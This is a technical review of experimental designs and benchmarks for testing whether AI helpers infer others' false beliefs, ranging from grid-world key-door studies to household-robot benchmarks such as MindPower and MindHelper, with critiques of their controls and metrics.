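A new helping test should include the following controls. The first three apply to every condition, and the others add conditions or measurements.

- **Matched absence and manner.** The actor leaves and returns in both conditions, and only the timing of the change differs. Whoever makes the change behaves in the same way each time, without any trickery.
- **Two plausible goals.** The actor might want either of two objects, so the helper doesn't have to imagine why anyone would want an empty box open.
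- **One useful kind of help.** The helper can act only once, and the wrong choice does the actor no good.
- **A measure of the goal prior.** In some trials, the actor returns and stops before approaching anything, and the experimenter records what the helper does for her.
- **A choice that the belief does not explain.** The mistaken actor sometimes tries a third container. A helper that uses her belief to infer her goal should respond differently from when she tries the container that her belief favours.
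- **An ignorant actor.** She has shown the same interest in the object as the mistaken actor but never learned where it was, and the helper may do nothing.
- **A mistake about identity.** This is needed only if the experimenter wants to claim that the helper represents how the actor thinks of an object, as well as where she thinks it is.

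## Building and running the test in a grid-world

Some controls that are hard to arrange with human actors are easy in a grid-world. A scripted actor can't giggle, glance at the right box or tug harder than usual, and it can leave and return in the same way in every condition. But a program trained on thousands of episodes can learn any regularity they contain, so the designer has to build episodes in which only the actor's belief reliably indicates which help is best.

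### The world and the actor

A map of about 11 by 11 cells is big enough. Suppose it has four doors of different colours, each with its own key, and the actor must fetch the key to the door it wants to go through. The program should place the doors, keys and walls at random in each episode so that the helper can't memorise the answers. It should also simulate each layout in advance and discard those in which a mistaken actor would take the same route as an informed one, because the actor's belief makes no difference there.

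The actor sees only the cells in its field of view and remembers where it last saw each object. A script can maintain this memory with three rules:

1. While an object is in view, record where it is.
2. While it is out of view, keep the last record.
3. If the recorded place comes into view and the object is not there, delete the record and start searching.

An outdated record is a false belief, a missing record is ignorance, and an up-to-date record is a true belief. The experimenter can read these records at any step, but can't observe a child's beliefs directly. Under the third rule, a mistaken actor becomes an ignorant one as soon as it reaches the old place and finds the wrong door there. Help after that point is weak evidence that the helper noticed the mistake, because by then the actor is visibly searching.

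The swap event comes after the actor has seen the door it wants and gone to get the key. The program switches that door with another, and the actor may or may not see this happen. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind*, match the steps of the Sally–Anne task to three grid-world tests of this kind. The actor's errand corresponds to Sally's absence, and the swap to Anne moving the toy. In that comparison, all three tests end with the question of what the actor will do next, whereas a helping test ends with another agent getting the chance to intervene.

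### Matched episodes

It is better to have the same swap in both episodes and vary only whether the actor sees it. For example, the doors could change places one step before they leave the actor's view in one episode and one step after in the other. When the actor picks up the key, the map and the actor's path are then identical in the two episodes. If only one episode had a swap, both the world and the actor's belief would differ between episodes, and a helper could pass by helping whenever something has moved.

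The timing of the swap alone then indicates whether the actor saw it, since the actor misses the late swaps. Varying the actor's field of view between episodes solves this problem. An actor that sees only a 3×3 square will miss some early swaps, and one that sees a 9×9 square will notice some late ones.

If the helper can already tell which door the actor wants, the actor's belief determines whether the actor needs help. The helper then has to decide before the point where an informed actor's route would differ from an uninformed one's, because after that the route reveals what the actor believes. If the helper can't tell which door the actor wants, the belief determines which help to give, as in the design with two swapped objects. A coloured key would reveal the goal, so this version needs one key that fits every door.

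### What the helper sees and does

The helper should see the whole map, the swap and the actor's movements, but not the actor's goal or memory, or any label for the condition. If the helper can't see everything, the experimenter has to check that it saw the swap. The helper also needs a way to learn how far the actor can see, either from a number in its input or by watching the actor in earlier episodes.

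The kinds of help available affect what the test can show. If the helper can take over the actor's movements, it can succeed without knowing why the actor was going wrong. If it can fetch an object, its choice of object reveals which goal it has inferred. If it can send a message about where one object is, its choice of message can reveal which of the actor's beliefs it thinks is wrong, because telling an actor something it already knows has no effect. In every version, the helper must have the option of doing nothing, so that the test can measure restraint.

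Doing nothing is a sensible choice only if helping carries a penalty. Suppose the door the actor wants is now 4 steps away. An actor that saw the swap walks straight there. An actor that missed it takes 6 steps to the old place and 8 more searching, for a total of 14. The helper can direct the actor along the shortest route, with a penalty equivalent to 3 steps.

| | Actor missed the swap | Actor saw the swap |
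|---|---|---|
| Steps without help | 14 | 4 |
| Steps with help | 4 | 4 |
| Steps saved | 10 | 0 |
| Steps saved minus the price of help | 7 | −3 |

Helping is worthwhile only if the actor missed the swap. If the helper assigns probability *q* to this, the expected gain from helping is 10*q* − 3 steps, so it should help when *q* is above 0.3. For the two conditions to call for different choices, helping must take more than 0 and fewer than 10 steps. If it took no steps, the helper would lose nothing by helping every time, and if it took more than 10, helping would never be worthwhile.

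The helper must also act early. If the old and new places are 6 steps apart, directing the actor once it has reached the old place saves only 2 of the 8 steps it would spend searching, which is less than the penalty for helping. A helper that waits until the actor is visibly in trouble therefore does worse than one that anticipates the mistake.

The mix of episodes matters as much as the penalty for helping. If the actor misses half of the swaps, a helper that always helps gains an average of 2 steps per episode, while one that helps only mistaken actors gains 3.5. If the actor misses nine swaps out of ten, the averages are 6 and 6.3, which are too close to distinguish the two helpers well. An even mix separates them better. The experimenter should also report how often the helper acts in each condition.

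### ToMnet: predicting without helping

Researchers used swap events in grid-worlds to test prediction before they used them to test help. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) built ToMnet, a neural network that learns to predict what other agents will do. One part of the network summarises an agent's past episodes, another summarises the current episode so far, and a third combines the two summaries to make predictions. ToMnet's input is the entire grid, including what the agent can't see, so it has to learn that the agent's view is limited.

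In the main false-belief experiment, the agents saw a 5×5 square around themselves. They had learned by trial and error to reach a marked cell first and then go to whichever of four objects they preferred. When an agent stepped on the marked cell, the objects had a 10 per cent chance of changing places. This was rare enough for the agents to keep relying on what they remembered.

Rabinowitz and colleagues set up a version of the Sally–Anne task. An agent saw its preferred object, had to walk away from it to the marked cell, and could then turn back. If the agent could see that the object had moved, it became much less likely to turn back. If the object moved out of its sight, its next step was the same as if nothing had changed. ToMnet, which had been trained on 40 agents and was tested on new ones, predicted this pattern. However, it did not learn a sharp boundary at the edge of the agent's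 view, and wrongly predicted that some distant changes would affect the agent's next step.

The same pattern appeared when the researchers compared each ordinary episode with a copy that differed only in whether a swap took place. It even appeared when ToMnet had never seen a swap in training, so the network can't simply have memorised how agents behave after one. But it could have made these predictions by learning, from episodes without swaps, that agents return to places where they have seen something they want and that distant objects have little influence on their next step. Rabinowitz and colleagues caution against crediting any special feature of ToMnet, and conclude that such an ability can arise just from watching competent agents whose view is limited.

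ToMnet observed the agents but never acted. Rabinowitz and colleagues said an important next step was to put it inside an agent that has to deal with others.

### The key-door experiments

Nguyen and colleagues took that step in their grid-world study. The world contains keys and doors in red, green, blue and yellow. Each actor prefers one colour, and the episode ends when it picks up the key of that colour and reaches the matching door. The actors remember every cell they have visited and correct their beliefs when they see that something has moved.

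There are 32 types of actor, one for each combination of four colours, four fields of view (3×3, 5×5, 7×7 and 9×9) and two ways of searching. A *random-actor* wanders until it finds the object it wants. A *hypo-actor*, short for "hypothesis testing actor", guesses where the object is, goes there to check, and guesses again if it was wrong.

The researchers' network, Trait-ToM, takes three past episodes of an actor's behaviour and condenses them into a list of numbers that represents the actor's lasting traits. ToMnet makes a similar summary but feeds it to its prediction network as one more input. In Trait-ToM, a second network uses the summary to set the weights of the prediction network's final layers. Weights determine how a network turns inputs into outputs, so Trait-ToM in effect builds a slightly different predictor for each actor. It then predicts the actor's preferred colour, next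 action and current intention (to find, go to or pick up something), as well as the cells the actor will visit.

When both networks trained on a mixture of all the actors, Trait-ToM predicted hypo-actors' intentions correctly 82.1 per cent of the time, compared with 75.9 per cent for ToMnet. For their next actions, the figures were 60.5 and 59.6 per cent. Trait-ToM's advantage was larger when the networks were given one type of actor at a time. In one such sequence, it predicted hypo-actors' intentions correctly 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with 46.6 per cent for ToMnet.

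The false-belief test came in a direct and an indirect form. In the direct form, a hypo-actor returned with its key in episodes with and without a swap. The researchers measured how much the swap changed which cells the actor visited afterwards, then compared this with the change each network predicted. Depending on the actor's field of view, the correlation between predicted and actual change ranged from 0.86 to 0.94 for Trait-ToM and from 0.85 to 0.93 for ToMnet. Trait-ToM was reliably better for every field of view, but by at most 0.02.

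The indirect form was a helping test in which the swap happened right after the actor picked up the key. The assistant saw the entire map and received predictions from either ToMnet or Trait-ToM. At each step it could tell the actor which action to take or give no instruction. The actor was *obedient*, meaning it followed any instruction and otherwise carried on with its own plan.

The researchers built two kinds of assistant. One follows a fixed rule at every step:

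1. Get the actor's predicted next action and predicted goal from the theory-of-mind network.
2. Work out the near-optimal action for that goal, given where everything really is.
3. If the two actions are the same, do nothing.
4. Otherwise, tell the actor to take the near-optimal action.

This version corrects an apparent misprint. The published algorithm returns the *predicted* action in the last step, so the assistant would tell the actor to do what it was about to do anyway. According to the paper's text, the assistant should give the near-optimal action.

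The other assistant learned when to help by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward. Its input combined the state of the map with the actor's predicted goal, intention and next action. Each intervention carried a penalty, which encouraged the assistant to help only when the actor needed it. The rule-based assistant ignored this penalty and stepped in even if the actor's predicted action was only slightly worse than the best one.

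The researchers tested the assistants on hypo-actors with a 3×3 field of view and averaged the results over six runs. Actors reached their goal more often with any assistant than alone. The assistants trained with reinforcement learning did better than the rule-based ones in both success rate and speed. Of the two trained assistants, the one with Trait-ToM had the higher success rate and the shorter episodes, although it intervened less often than the one with ToMnet.

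### What the help reveals

Nguyen and colleagues conclude from these results that understanding false belief is important when helping others. The design supports a narrower conclusion, that knowing the actor's belief was useful mainly for deciding when to help. The assistant didn't need that belief to work out the actor's goal. An actor's past episodes reveal its favourite colour, and the researchers note that both networks predicted it precisely. By the time of the swap, the actor was also carrying a key of that colour.

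An assistant could achieve a high success rate without considering the actor's beliefs. It could work out the best route to the door of the right colour and dictate every step, and an obedient actor would always arrive, but with far more help than necessary. The number of interventions is therefore more informative than the success rate. The most interesting result is that the assistant with Trait-ToM succeeded more often with fewer interventions.

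Even this result has other possible explanations. Trait-ToM predicted actors' behavior better than ToMnet did in general, including which way they would turn while searching. An actor that sees only nine cells spends much of its time searching, so better predictions about searching could avoid many interventions without any improvement in tracking false beliefs. To separate these explanations, the researchers could have counted only the interventions between the swap and the moment the actor reached the old place.

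The most important missing comparison is with an assistant that has no theory-of-mind model. Nguyen and colleagues describe their assistant as working with or without one, but they report results only for assistants that used ToMnet or Trait-ToM, and for actors that had no help. Three simple assistants would have made the results easier to interpret:

- **One that always gives the best action.** It sets the highest success rate possible and shows how much help that takes.
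- **One that knows the actor's goal but gets no predictions about its behaviour.** If it learned to help as efficiently as the others, the theory-of-mind network would be adding nothing beyond the colour.
- **One that assumes the actor knows where everything is.** Under the four-step rule, it would expect a competent actor to take the best action every time, so it would never help.

The last of these also shows a strength of the design, which is that a rule-based assistant must predict the actor's mistake before it can help. An assistant could make that prediction without attributing a belief to the actor, though. A network could learn that actors with a key walk back to where they last saw the matching door, and predict the mistake from that.

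Testing actors with wider views would also have been useful. An actor with a 9×9 view sees some swaps that an actor with a 3×3 view misses, so for the same swap on the same map, the right response could be to help one actor and leave the other alone.

### Other helpers in grid-worlds

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *A Brain-Inspired Theory of Mind Spiking Neural Network for Reducing Safety Risks*, tested a helper that protects others from danger. The helper is a bystander that uses a spiking neural network, whose units communicate in brief pulses, somewhat as neurons do. It shares a 7×7 grid with two pedestrians heading to different goals, and walls can hide the agents from one another. The bystander works out what a pedestrian can see, infers from the pedestrian's past movements how careful it is, predicts its next step, and stops it if that step looks dangerous. Each agent starts with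 50 points and loses 3 for every step and 40 for a collision. The bystander also loses 10 if it helps.

The researchers gave one pedestrian three types of behavior and ran 100 random layouts for each. A reckless pedestrian heads for its goal regardless of others, an experienced one avoids others it can see, and a cautious one also keeps away from walls. With the model, the bystander clearly reduced the danger to reckless and experienced pedestrians. It made almost no difference to cautious ones, which it usually left alone. The bystander's own average score was 35.9 points when the pedestrian was reckless and 37.8 when it was cautious.

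This is good evidence of restraint, but most of it concerns the pedestrians' habits. A bystander can save a reckless pedestrian without considering what the pedestrian sees, because a reckless pedestrian would walk into others anyway. The experienced pedestrian is more informative, since it gets into danger mainly when a wall hides someone. Even then, it may not know that anyone is there, which is different from having a false belief about where they are. Zhao and colleagues compared the bystander only with the same bystander without the model. A better comparison would be a bystander that predicts each pedestrian's next step but assumes that pedestrians can see through walls.

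Some helpers ignore goals as well as beliefs. *AvE* (2020) describes an assistant that doesn't know what a person wants and tries to increase their *empowerment*, which is roughly how much their actions can affect what happens next. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021) applies a similar idea in a grid-world where an agent wants an apple on the far side of a door that only the helper can open. The helper learns to open the door because this gives the other agent more places to go. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) explains that such methods are appealing because the helper can be useful without inferring anyone's goals.

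A helper of this kind would pass any test in which the right help also gives the actor the most options. A designer can prevent this by offering kinds of help that leave the actor equally free, such as fetching a red key or a blue one. A choice between opening a door and leaving it shut would not work, because the open door gives the actor more options.

*MindZero* tests the opposite combination, a helper that has to infer a goal but not a belief. Everyone can see the whole grid, so nobody has a false belief. A simulated person wants to bring together two blocks of particular colours, and the helper has to work out which two and help finish the task faster. Two small models trained with the paper's method shortened the task by 23.0 and 24.5 per cent, but made almost no difference without this training. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash, larger models that newer ones have since replaced, gave no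 speed-up when they had to respond without extended reasoning. Their guesses about the goal kept changing, so the helper kept changing direction and never picked up a block in time. Speed alone can't distinguish this failure from that of a helper that never guessed the goal correctly, so it is worth recording the helper's guesses as well.

Other studies include false beliefs but ask only for predictions. *Memory-Augmented Theory of Mind Network* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) makes the key-door world harder by dividing it into three rooms and lighting only the room that the actor is in. The actor sees the keys in one room, passes through a second, and learns in the third which key it needs. While it is away, the keys may change places in the dark. When it returns, the observer can see where the keys are now, but must remember where they were at the start to realise that the actor is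 mistaken. The researchers had in mind a robot that follows and helps a person, but they scored the network on predicting where the actor would go.

*ToM2Vec* (2026) uses a kitchen based on the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, with cupboards that hide the ingredients. An overseer watches one player put the ingredients away and another rearrange them, then predicts where the first player will look for each one. As in the Sally–Anne task, a control question checks whether the overseer knows where the ingredients really are, and helping tests could include the same check.

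### Testing for learned shortcuts

Artificial agents usually get far more practice than children. Mao and colleagues cite an estimate that ToMnet needed 32 million examples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old. An infant learning this way would need about 175,000 labelled examples a day. With so much practice on one kind of episode, a program can learn rules that work only in episodes of that kind.

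*Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Labash, Aru and colleagues, 2020) studies competition in a grid-world based on experiments in which a low-ranking chimpanzee took food that a dominant one couldn't see. The learning agent gained 1,000 points for taking food that the dominant agent couldn't see and lost 1,000 for taking food that it could. After 20 million steps of training, the best version took the food in 93 per cent of safe trials and left it in 99 per cent of unsafe ones. Another version took the food in only 33 per cent of safe trials. The two kinds of trial need separate scores because an agent that never took any food would have a perfect record on the unsafe ones.

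Labash and colleagues call what their agents learned "level 0" perspective taking because children and chimpanzees pass such tests without being trained on them. The researchers recommend stringent tests of whether the agents' ability carries over to new situations.

A designer can start by listing the rules that a program might have learned. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) does this for written theory-of-mind questions by having a language model look through a sample and suggest shortcuts, such as choosing the last place where someone saw the object. In a grid-world, a designer can easily turn each suspected rule into a simple helper and run it through the test. If the helper scores well, the test needs new episodes in which its rule gives the wrong answer. The table lists some episodes that a designer could hold back from training. In all of them, the helper knows which door the actor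 wants, and the penalty for helping is the same as before.

| New feature of the episode | Rule that would fail | What the helper should do |
|---|---|---|
| The actor has a field of view that did not occur in training | Treat swaps beyond a fixed distance as unseen | Help only if this actor could not see the swap |
| A wall hides a nearby swap from the actor | Treat nearby swaps as seen | Help |
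| A second unseen swap puts the doors back | Help after any unseen swap | Do nothing, because the actor's belief is true again |
| The unseen swap involves two doors the actor does not want | Help after any unseen swap | Do nothing |
| The actor catches sight of the door's new position on its way back | Help any actor that missed the swap | Do nothing, because the actor now knows |
| A gap in a wall closes while the actor is away | Help only after swaps | Help if the actor is heading for the gap |

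The double swap is especially useful because the actor misses two events but its belief is still true. A helper that tracks only what the actor did not see would help, while one that compares the actor's belief with the facts would not. The closed gap is a harder test because the helper has to apply what it has learned to a belief about a route.

Researchers have already run some tests of this general kind on prediction. ToMnet, for example, succeeded without swaps in its training. In their study of lit and dark rooms, Nguyen and colleagues trained their network on maps with three rooms and also tested it on maps with five. It still predicted the actor's preferred colour better than ToMnet did, though this tested memory for goals, not false belief. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026), simulated pedestrians choose among 24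 places. All the places are open, but each pedestrian wrongly believes that some are closed. The network has to predict where pedestrians will go, including some whose combinations of false beliefs were held back from training.

Doering and colleagues also built their network to let an experimenter change the belief it attributes to a pedestrian and see whether the prediction changes. Marking a place as closed in the attributed belief made the network less likely to predict that the pedestrian would go there, though the effect was not simple. A helper with the same structure could be tested directly by keeping the episode the same, changing only the belief that the helper attributes to the actor, and seeing whether the helper acts differently.

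This is not possible with most networks because no particular part is known to represent the belief. Labash and colleagues instead trained a simple classifier to read from their agents' internal activity whether the dominant agent could see the food. It worked for three of their four versions, which shows that the information was present but not that the agent used it to decide what to do.

A helper that fails on a new field of view may still be able to track beliefs. It has to infer from a few past episodes how far the actor can see, and some fields of view lead to nearly identical behaviour. ToMnet's summaries of past behaviour easily distinguished agents with a 3×3 field of view from the others but barely separated 7×7 agents from 9×9 ones. The experimenter can check whether the helper is failing to infer the field of view or to track beliefs by rerunning the same episodes and telling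 it which cells the actor can see.

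## Tests with robots and in household simulators

In a grid-world, the helper usually receives the map as data, so it can't mistake one door for another. A robot in a kitchen has to recognise people and objects from camera images, notice who moved what and who saw it happen, and then help through a series of small actions, such as opening the fridge and picking up an apple. A mistake at any of these stages can look like a failure to consider what the actor believes. Household scenes also take a long time to make, and designers have often left out the matched true-belief scenes needed to interpret a success.

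### Robots that keep track of beliefs

*Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* (2026) traces the field to a 2002 paper by Brian Scassellati, the first systematic attempt to bring theories of how children come to understand other minds into robotics. Gray and Breazeal, in *Toward Helpful Robot Teammates*, argued that a robot able to infer mental states from behaviour could offer people more relevant help. Breazeal, Gray and Berlin (2009), in *An Embodied Cognition Approach to Mindreading Skills for Socially Intelligent Robots*, then presented a system that lets a humanoid robot infer its partner's beliefs, desires and intentions from the partner's visible behaviour. Shvo, Hari and colleagues (2022), in *Proactive Robotic Assistance via Theory of Mind*, took a more formal approach, combining a logic of belief with an automated planner, a program that searches for a series of actions leading to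 a goal. They worked through an example set in a kitchen.

*Joint Inference of States, Robot Knowledge, and Human (False-)Beliefs* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2020) included a helping task with two well-matched scenes. In both, one person empties one of two boxes, and a second person later reaches for the empty one. If the second person did not see it being emptied, he presumably wants what was inside, so the helper should hand him the other box. If he watched, he presumably wants to throw the empty box away, so the helper should pass it to him. This gives the actor with a true belief a believable reason for reaching, which the two-box test lacked.

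However, the designers built the inference from belief to goal into the system. It picks the object that the person is reaching for unless it detects a false belief, in which case it picks another suitable object nearby. Its help will therefore change between the conditions as long as it can tell them apart, so the test mainly measures its visual perception. It answered 94 per cent of questions correctly when the person's belief was true and 93 per cent when it was false, while random guessing would get about half right. These figures combine the helping task with Sally–Anne questions.

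A harder test used four cameras and rooms full of similar cups. The system assumed that people think an object is where they last saw it. It correctly answered 81 per cent of 200 questions about where someone thought a cup was. In a separate test of where the cups really were, it was right 98 per cent of the time for cups nobody had touched, but 82 per cent of the time for cups that people had handled three times. Many of its errors about belief may therefore have come from losing track of the cups.

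Hellou, Vinanzi and Cangelosi (2023), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind for False Belief Understanding in Human-Robot Interaction*, adapted the two-box test for Pepper, a humanoid robot running a version of the Bayesian model by Baker and colleagues. The toy was a red ball, and the actor stood beside the empty box instead of pulling at it. If the actor had been out of the room when the ball was moved, Pepper pointed to the ball's new location. If he had stayed, Pepper said that he was not interested in the ball.

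Pepper's response changed in the right way, but the researchers report only one interaction in each condition. As in the original experiment with children, the person left the room in only one condition. Pepper judged whether he had seen the move by the number of people in view, so it might well have treated someone who stayed but looked away as having seen it. In the true-belief condition, Pepper responded with a remark, so the test doesn't show whether it would have helped him with the empty box.

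In *Where is My Favourite Toy?* (Hellou, Vinanzi and Cangelosi, 2024), the same researchers used a stronger design in a simulation. A child-like character stores a skateboard in one room and goes for a walk. While it is away, a second character leaves a ball in that room and takes the skateboard to another part of the building. When the first character returns, an observer can infer from its route which toy it wants only by considering where it thinks the toys are. The model's estimates of these beliefs mostly matched those the researchers had worked out by hand, though they sometimes lagged behind a change. The character misses the exchange in all three scenarios, so there is no true-belief version for comparison.

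### An experiment with 110 people

In *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?*, Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues (2025) put the human participants in the role of the mistaken actor. In an online experiment, 110 adults asked a simulated robot to tidy up a ball and a teddy bear, and chose which location it should go to first. Fog hid the toys, which had swapped places. Each participant interacted with one of four versions of the robot.

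| What the robot considers | What it does when it reaches a toy |
|---|---|
| Beliefs and wishes | Says that someone has moved the toys, and asks whether to pick this one up or go to the other |
| Beliefs only | Says that someone has swapped the toys, and picks this one up |
| Wishes only | Says that it is picking up the object the person suggested |
| Neither | Goes to the location the person did not choose, and says that it is picking up the object |

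Participants found the two robots that considered beliefs easier to understand and predict than the two that did not. They also rated the robot that considered both beliefs and wishes higher for theory of mind than those that considered only wishes (p = .045) or neither (p < .001). Considering wishes as well as beliefs made no reliable difference. Participants trusted the robot that considered only beliefs more than the one that considered neither, but no other difference in trust was reliable.

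These ratings don't show that people value a robot that tracks their beliefs. Every participant was mistaken, and the two robots that considered beliefs always announced the swap. A robot that announced every change to everyone, without any model of what people know, would have behaved the same way. One of the questions used to measure theory of mind asked how well the robot had helped the participant understand changes in the environment. The researchers could have tested whether people value belief tracking itself by letting some participants watch the swap, because a robot that tracks beliefs would have no reason to tell those participants about it.

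Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a study by Moritz Buehler and colleagues that measured how help affected a task. People made sushi with a robot, and when it told them about something they had missed, they noticed it much earlier than when it didn't. A hidden human operator controlled the robot, so the study shows that such help is useful, but not that a robot can decide when to give it.

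### MindPower

Recent tests use *vision–language models*, which take images or video as well as text. In *MindPower*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) made 590 scenes in two household simulators, VirtualHome and ThreeDWorld. In each scene, the model plays a robot that watches a video and decides how to help.

In the 390 false-belief-correction scenes, someone moves an object, and a person later comes back and looks for it. In the other 200, the robot has to work out an unstated goal. For example, a man in a wheelchair keeps changing direction in front of a fire hydrant that blocks his way, or someone puts a carrot on a chopping board and then starts searching, presumably for a knife. In 87 of these scenes, the robot has to infer the goal from a conversation.

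GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the stories, and five people removed the implausible ones. Recreating a story in a simulator took 25 to 70 minutes. Annotators then wrote a reference answer with six layers. In one scene, Alice leaves an apple on a table and goes out, and David moves the apple to the fridge.

| Layer | Reference answer, in brief |
|---|---|
| Perception | Alice left the apple on the table, David put it in the fridge, and Alice has come back and is walking around |
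| Belief | Alice is looking for the apple and thinks it is on the table, but it is in the fridge |
| Desire | I want to help Alice get the apple and resolve her mistake |
| Intention | I will take the apple out and hand it to her |
| Decision | Open the fridge and give Alice the apple |
| Action | walk(fridge), open(fridge), pick(apple), walk(Alice) |

For the first five layers, software measures how close the model's wording is in meaning to the reference. The action layer has two measures of its own:

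- ***Action correctness*** is the share of the reference actions that appear in the model's answer.
- ***Success rate*** is (2R₁ + 3R₂ + 5R_L) ÷ 10. R₁ measures the overlap in single items, R₂ the overlap in adjacent pairs, and R_L the longest sequence that both answers contain in the same order.

Both measures compare lists of actions without running the model's actions in the simulator, so the success rate, despite its name, does not measure whether the help worked. GPT-4o also marked each full answer out of 10 for consistency and for how well it took the robot's perspective.

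Zhang and colleagues kept a fifth of the scenes, about 118, for testing. They compared the models with nine trained people who watched the videos and wrote their own answers. They also trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on the remaining scenes.

| | Decision: similarity to reference | Action correctness | Success rate | GPT-4o's mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56.7 | 26.3% | 19.4% | 8.2 |
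| GPT-4o | 34.4 | 2.9% | 1.8% | 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.9 | 2.5% | 2.1% | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 26.6 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained | 47.1 | 15.4% | 11.8% | 8.9 |

### What the low scores measure

The table shows that people matched only about a quarter of the reference actions. Trained adults can surely tell that someone looking for her apple wants it, so they probably described sensible help in different words or with different steps. In the apple scene, the answer "open(refrigerator), grab(apple), give(apple, Alice)" describes the right help, but none of its actions would match the reference in a literal comparison. Several open models scored zero because they produced commands such as "scan()", which the robot cannot carry out.

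Training on the benchmark teaches a model the annotators' vocabulary as well as how to help, so the rise from 0.2 to 15.4 per cent comes from some mixture of the two. The ranking is different when GPT-4o does the marking, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and the trained model both scoring higher than people.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the six layers help a model act. GPT-4o's action correctness was 2.91 per cent with the six layers and 0.82 per cent when it gave only a decision and actions. This result is for one model, released in 2024, and depends on very few actions. If the average reference had four actions, as in the apple scene, the difference would be about ten actions in the whole test. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning gave 0.90 per cent, but its published prompt has no worked examples, while the other two prompts have two each.

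GPT-4o scored 39.5 for the belief layer and 2.9 for action correctness. These scores aren't comparable, because the first measures similarity in meaning and the second measures matching commands, so the difference between them doesn't show a gap between knowing what someone believes and acting on it.

Some of the failures began with perception. The models often described clothes or furniture and missed who had moved what. They also guessed goals from the room, predicting that a person in a kitchen wanted to clean when he was actually looking for something. Open models did much better in scenes with written dialogue, sometimes better than people, which suggests that much of the difficulty came from the video. A control question about where the apple is now would show how often a model had lost track of it.

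### Fetching the apple without attributing a belief

Even a perfect score on the false-belief scenes would be weak evidence of belief attribution. GPT-4o wrote the stories from three templates, all ending with someone returning to the object's original place. None has a true-belief version, in which Alice watches David put the apple in the fridge and then goes to the table anyway. A helper could therefore pass by following the rule "find the object that someone moved, and bring it to the person who came back", without considering what anyone believes.

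Zhang and colleagues nearly say this themselves when they note that a model can make mistakes in the earlier layers and still help correctly if it identifies the object's final location. The main prompt also includes a solved example with the same plot, in which David leaves a mug on a table and Mia puts it in the dishwasher. A model could copy this answer and change the names.

Two of the templates have a further problem. In both, three characters move the object in turn. One template then sends the second character back to the object's first location, although that character took it away from there. The example story supplied with both templates is even stranger. Jake leaves some perfume in the bathroom, Sarah moves it to a desk, and Mark moves it to a coffee table but then searches the bathroom.

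Mark put the perfume on the coffee table himself, so he is presumably looking for something else. A helper that attributed beliefs correctly would not bring him the perfume, but the template treats his return as a false-belief story. The annotators may have removed stories like this one. If any remain among the 104 scenes with three characters, a model could score lower for getting the person's belief right.

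The implicit-goal scenes don't have this problem, and they require the robot to infer a goal, but most of them don't test false belief. For example, a man whose way is blocked by a hydrant isn't mistaken about anything. A better test could combine implicit goals with false beliefs.

### MindHelper and the option of silence

Someone needs help in every MindPower scene, and the model answers only after the video ends. *MindHelper* removes both limits. The robot watches the same kinds of household scene as they unfold and decides at each step whether to act or do nothing. The simulator carries out any action, and the robot sees the result. The robot should do nothing until a false belief or an unmet goal stops the actor from making progress.

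This makes restraint part of the task, and the test needs separate measures for helping and holding back:

- **Precise intervention rate:** of the episodes in which the actor needs help, the share in which the robot steps in at a suitable time.
- **Precise silence rate:** of the episodes in which nobody needs help, the share in which the robot does nothing from start to finish.
- **Precision intervention accuracy:** the average of the two rates above.
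- **Task accuracy:** the share of episodes in which the robot's actions complete the task, as judged by people who watch the recordings.

The researchers connected nine existing models directly to the simulator. They also built MindClaw, a system that adds a memory and a set of rules around the models it uses.

| System | Precise intervention | Precise silence | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10.59% | 99.51% | 3.80% |
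| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.00% | 86.61% | 2.25% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 12.05% | 94.27% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.00% | 99.96% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 2.30% | 99.89% | 0.00% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 1.14% | 99.87% | 0.00% |
| Video-R1 | 12.00% | 99.31% | 0.00% |
| OneThinker | 0.00% | 100.00% | 0.00% |
| VideoAuto-R1 | 7.14% | 94.80% | 0.00% |
| MindClaw | 35.71% | 99.90% | 14.36% |

The paper's abstract gives MindClaw's precise intervention rate as 36.63 per cent, but the results table gives 35.71 per cent, and only the table's figure fits MindClaw's reported average of 67.81. Models used directly scored at most 12.05 per cent for precise intervention and 3.80 per cent for task accuracy.

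A high silence rate is evidence of restraint only if the helper also acts when someone needs it, since a robot that was switched off would score 100 per cent. It would also score 50 per cent on the average of the two rates, which is better than Gemini 3.1 Pro's 43 per cent. The researchers recognised this problem and counted how often each model did nothing for an entire episode. OneThinker did nothing in every episode, and Qwen3-VL-8B did nothing in 98.86 per cent of them.

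Action correctness, which measures how well an agent's actions match a reference list, is also a poor guide to whether its help works. MindClaw scored only 5.88 per cent on this measure but completed 14.36 per cent of its tasks. Task accuracy is therefore the more useful measure, even though people have to watch the recordings to assess it.

### How MindClaw decides when to help

MindClaw keeps a *belief table* with two kinds of entry: where each object is, and where each person thinks it is. At each step it works roughly as follows:

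1. It turns what it has just seen into a short structured description.
2. It updates the table if an object has moved or a person has learned something.
3. If a person seems to have a false belief or an unstated goal, it calls a reasoning module to judge whether this is holding the person up.
4. If so, it generates a short series of actions. Otherwise it does nothing.

A component called the Trigger selects which of these operations to perform next. It follows fixed rules in clear cases and uses a language model in the others. The researchers derived the rules from earlier successful and failed runs. Because MindClaw runs the modules that require more computation only when necessary, it used about half as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per episode as GPT-5.4.

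The belief table resembles the memory of a scripted grid-world actor, but it belongs to the helper. An experimenter can read it to see whether a failure came from a wrong belief entry or from a later step. When the researchers removed the rules, for instance, the Trigger did nothing in 60.55 per cent of cases where it should have recorded a person's belief, and task accuracy fell to 3.06 per cent.

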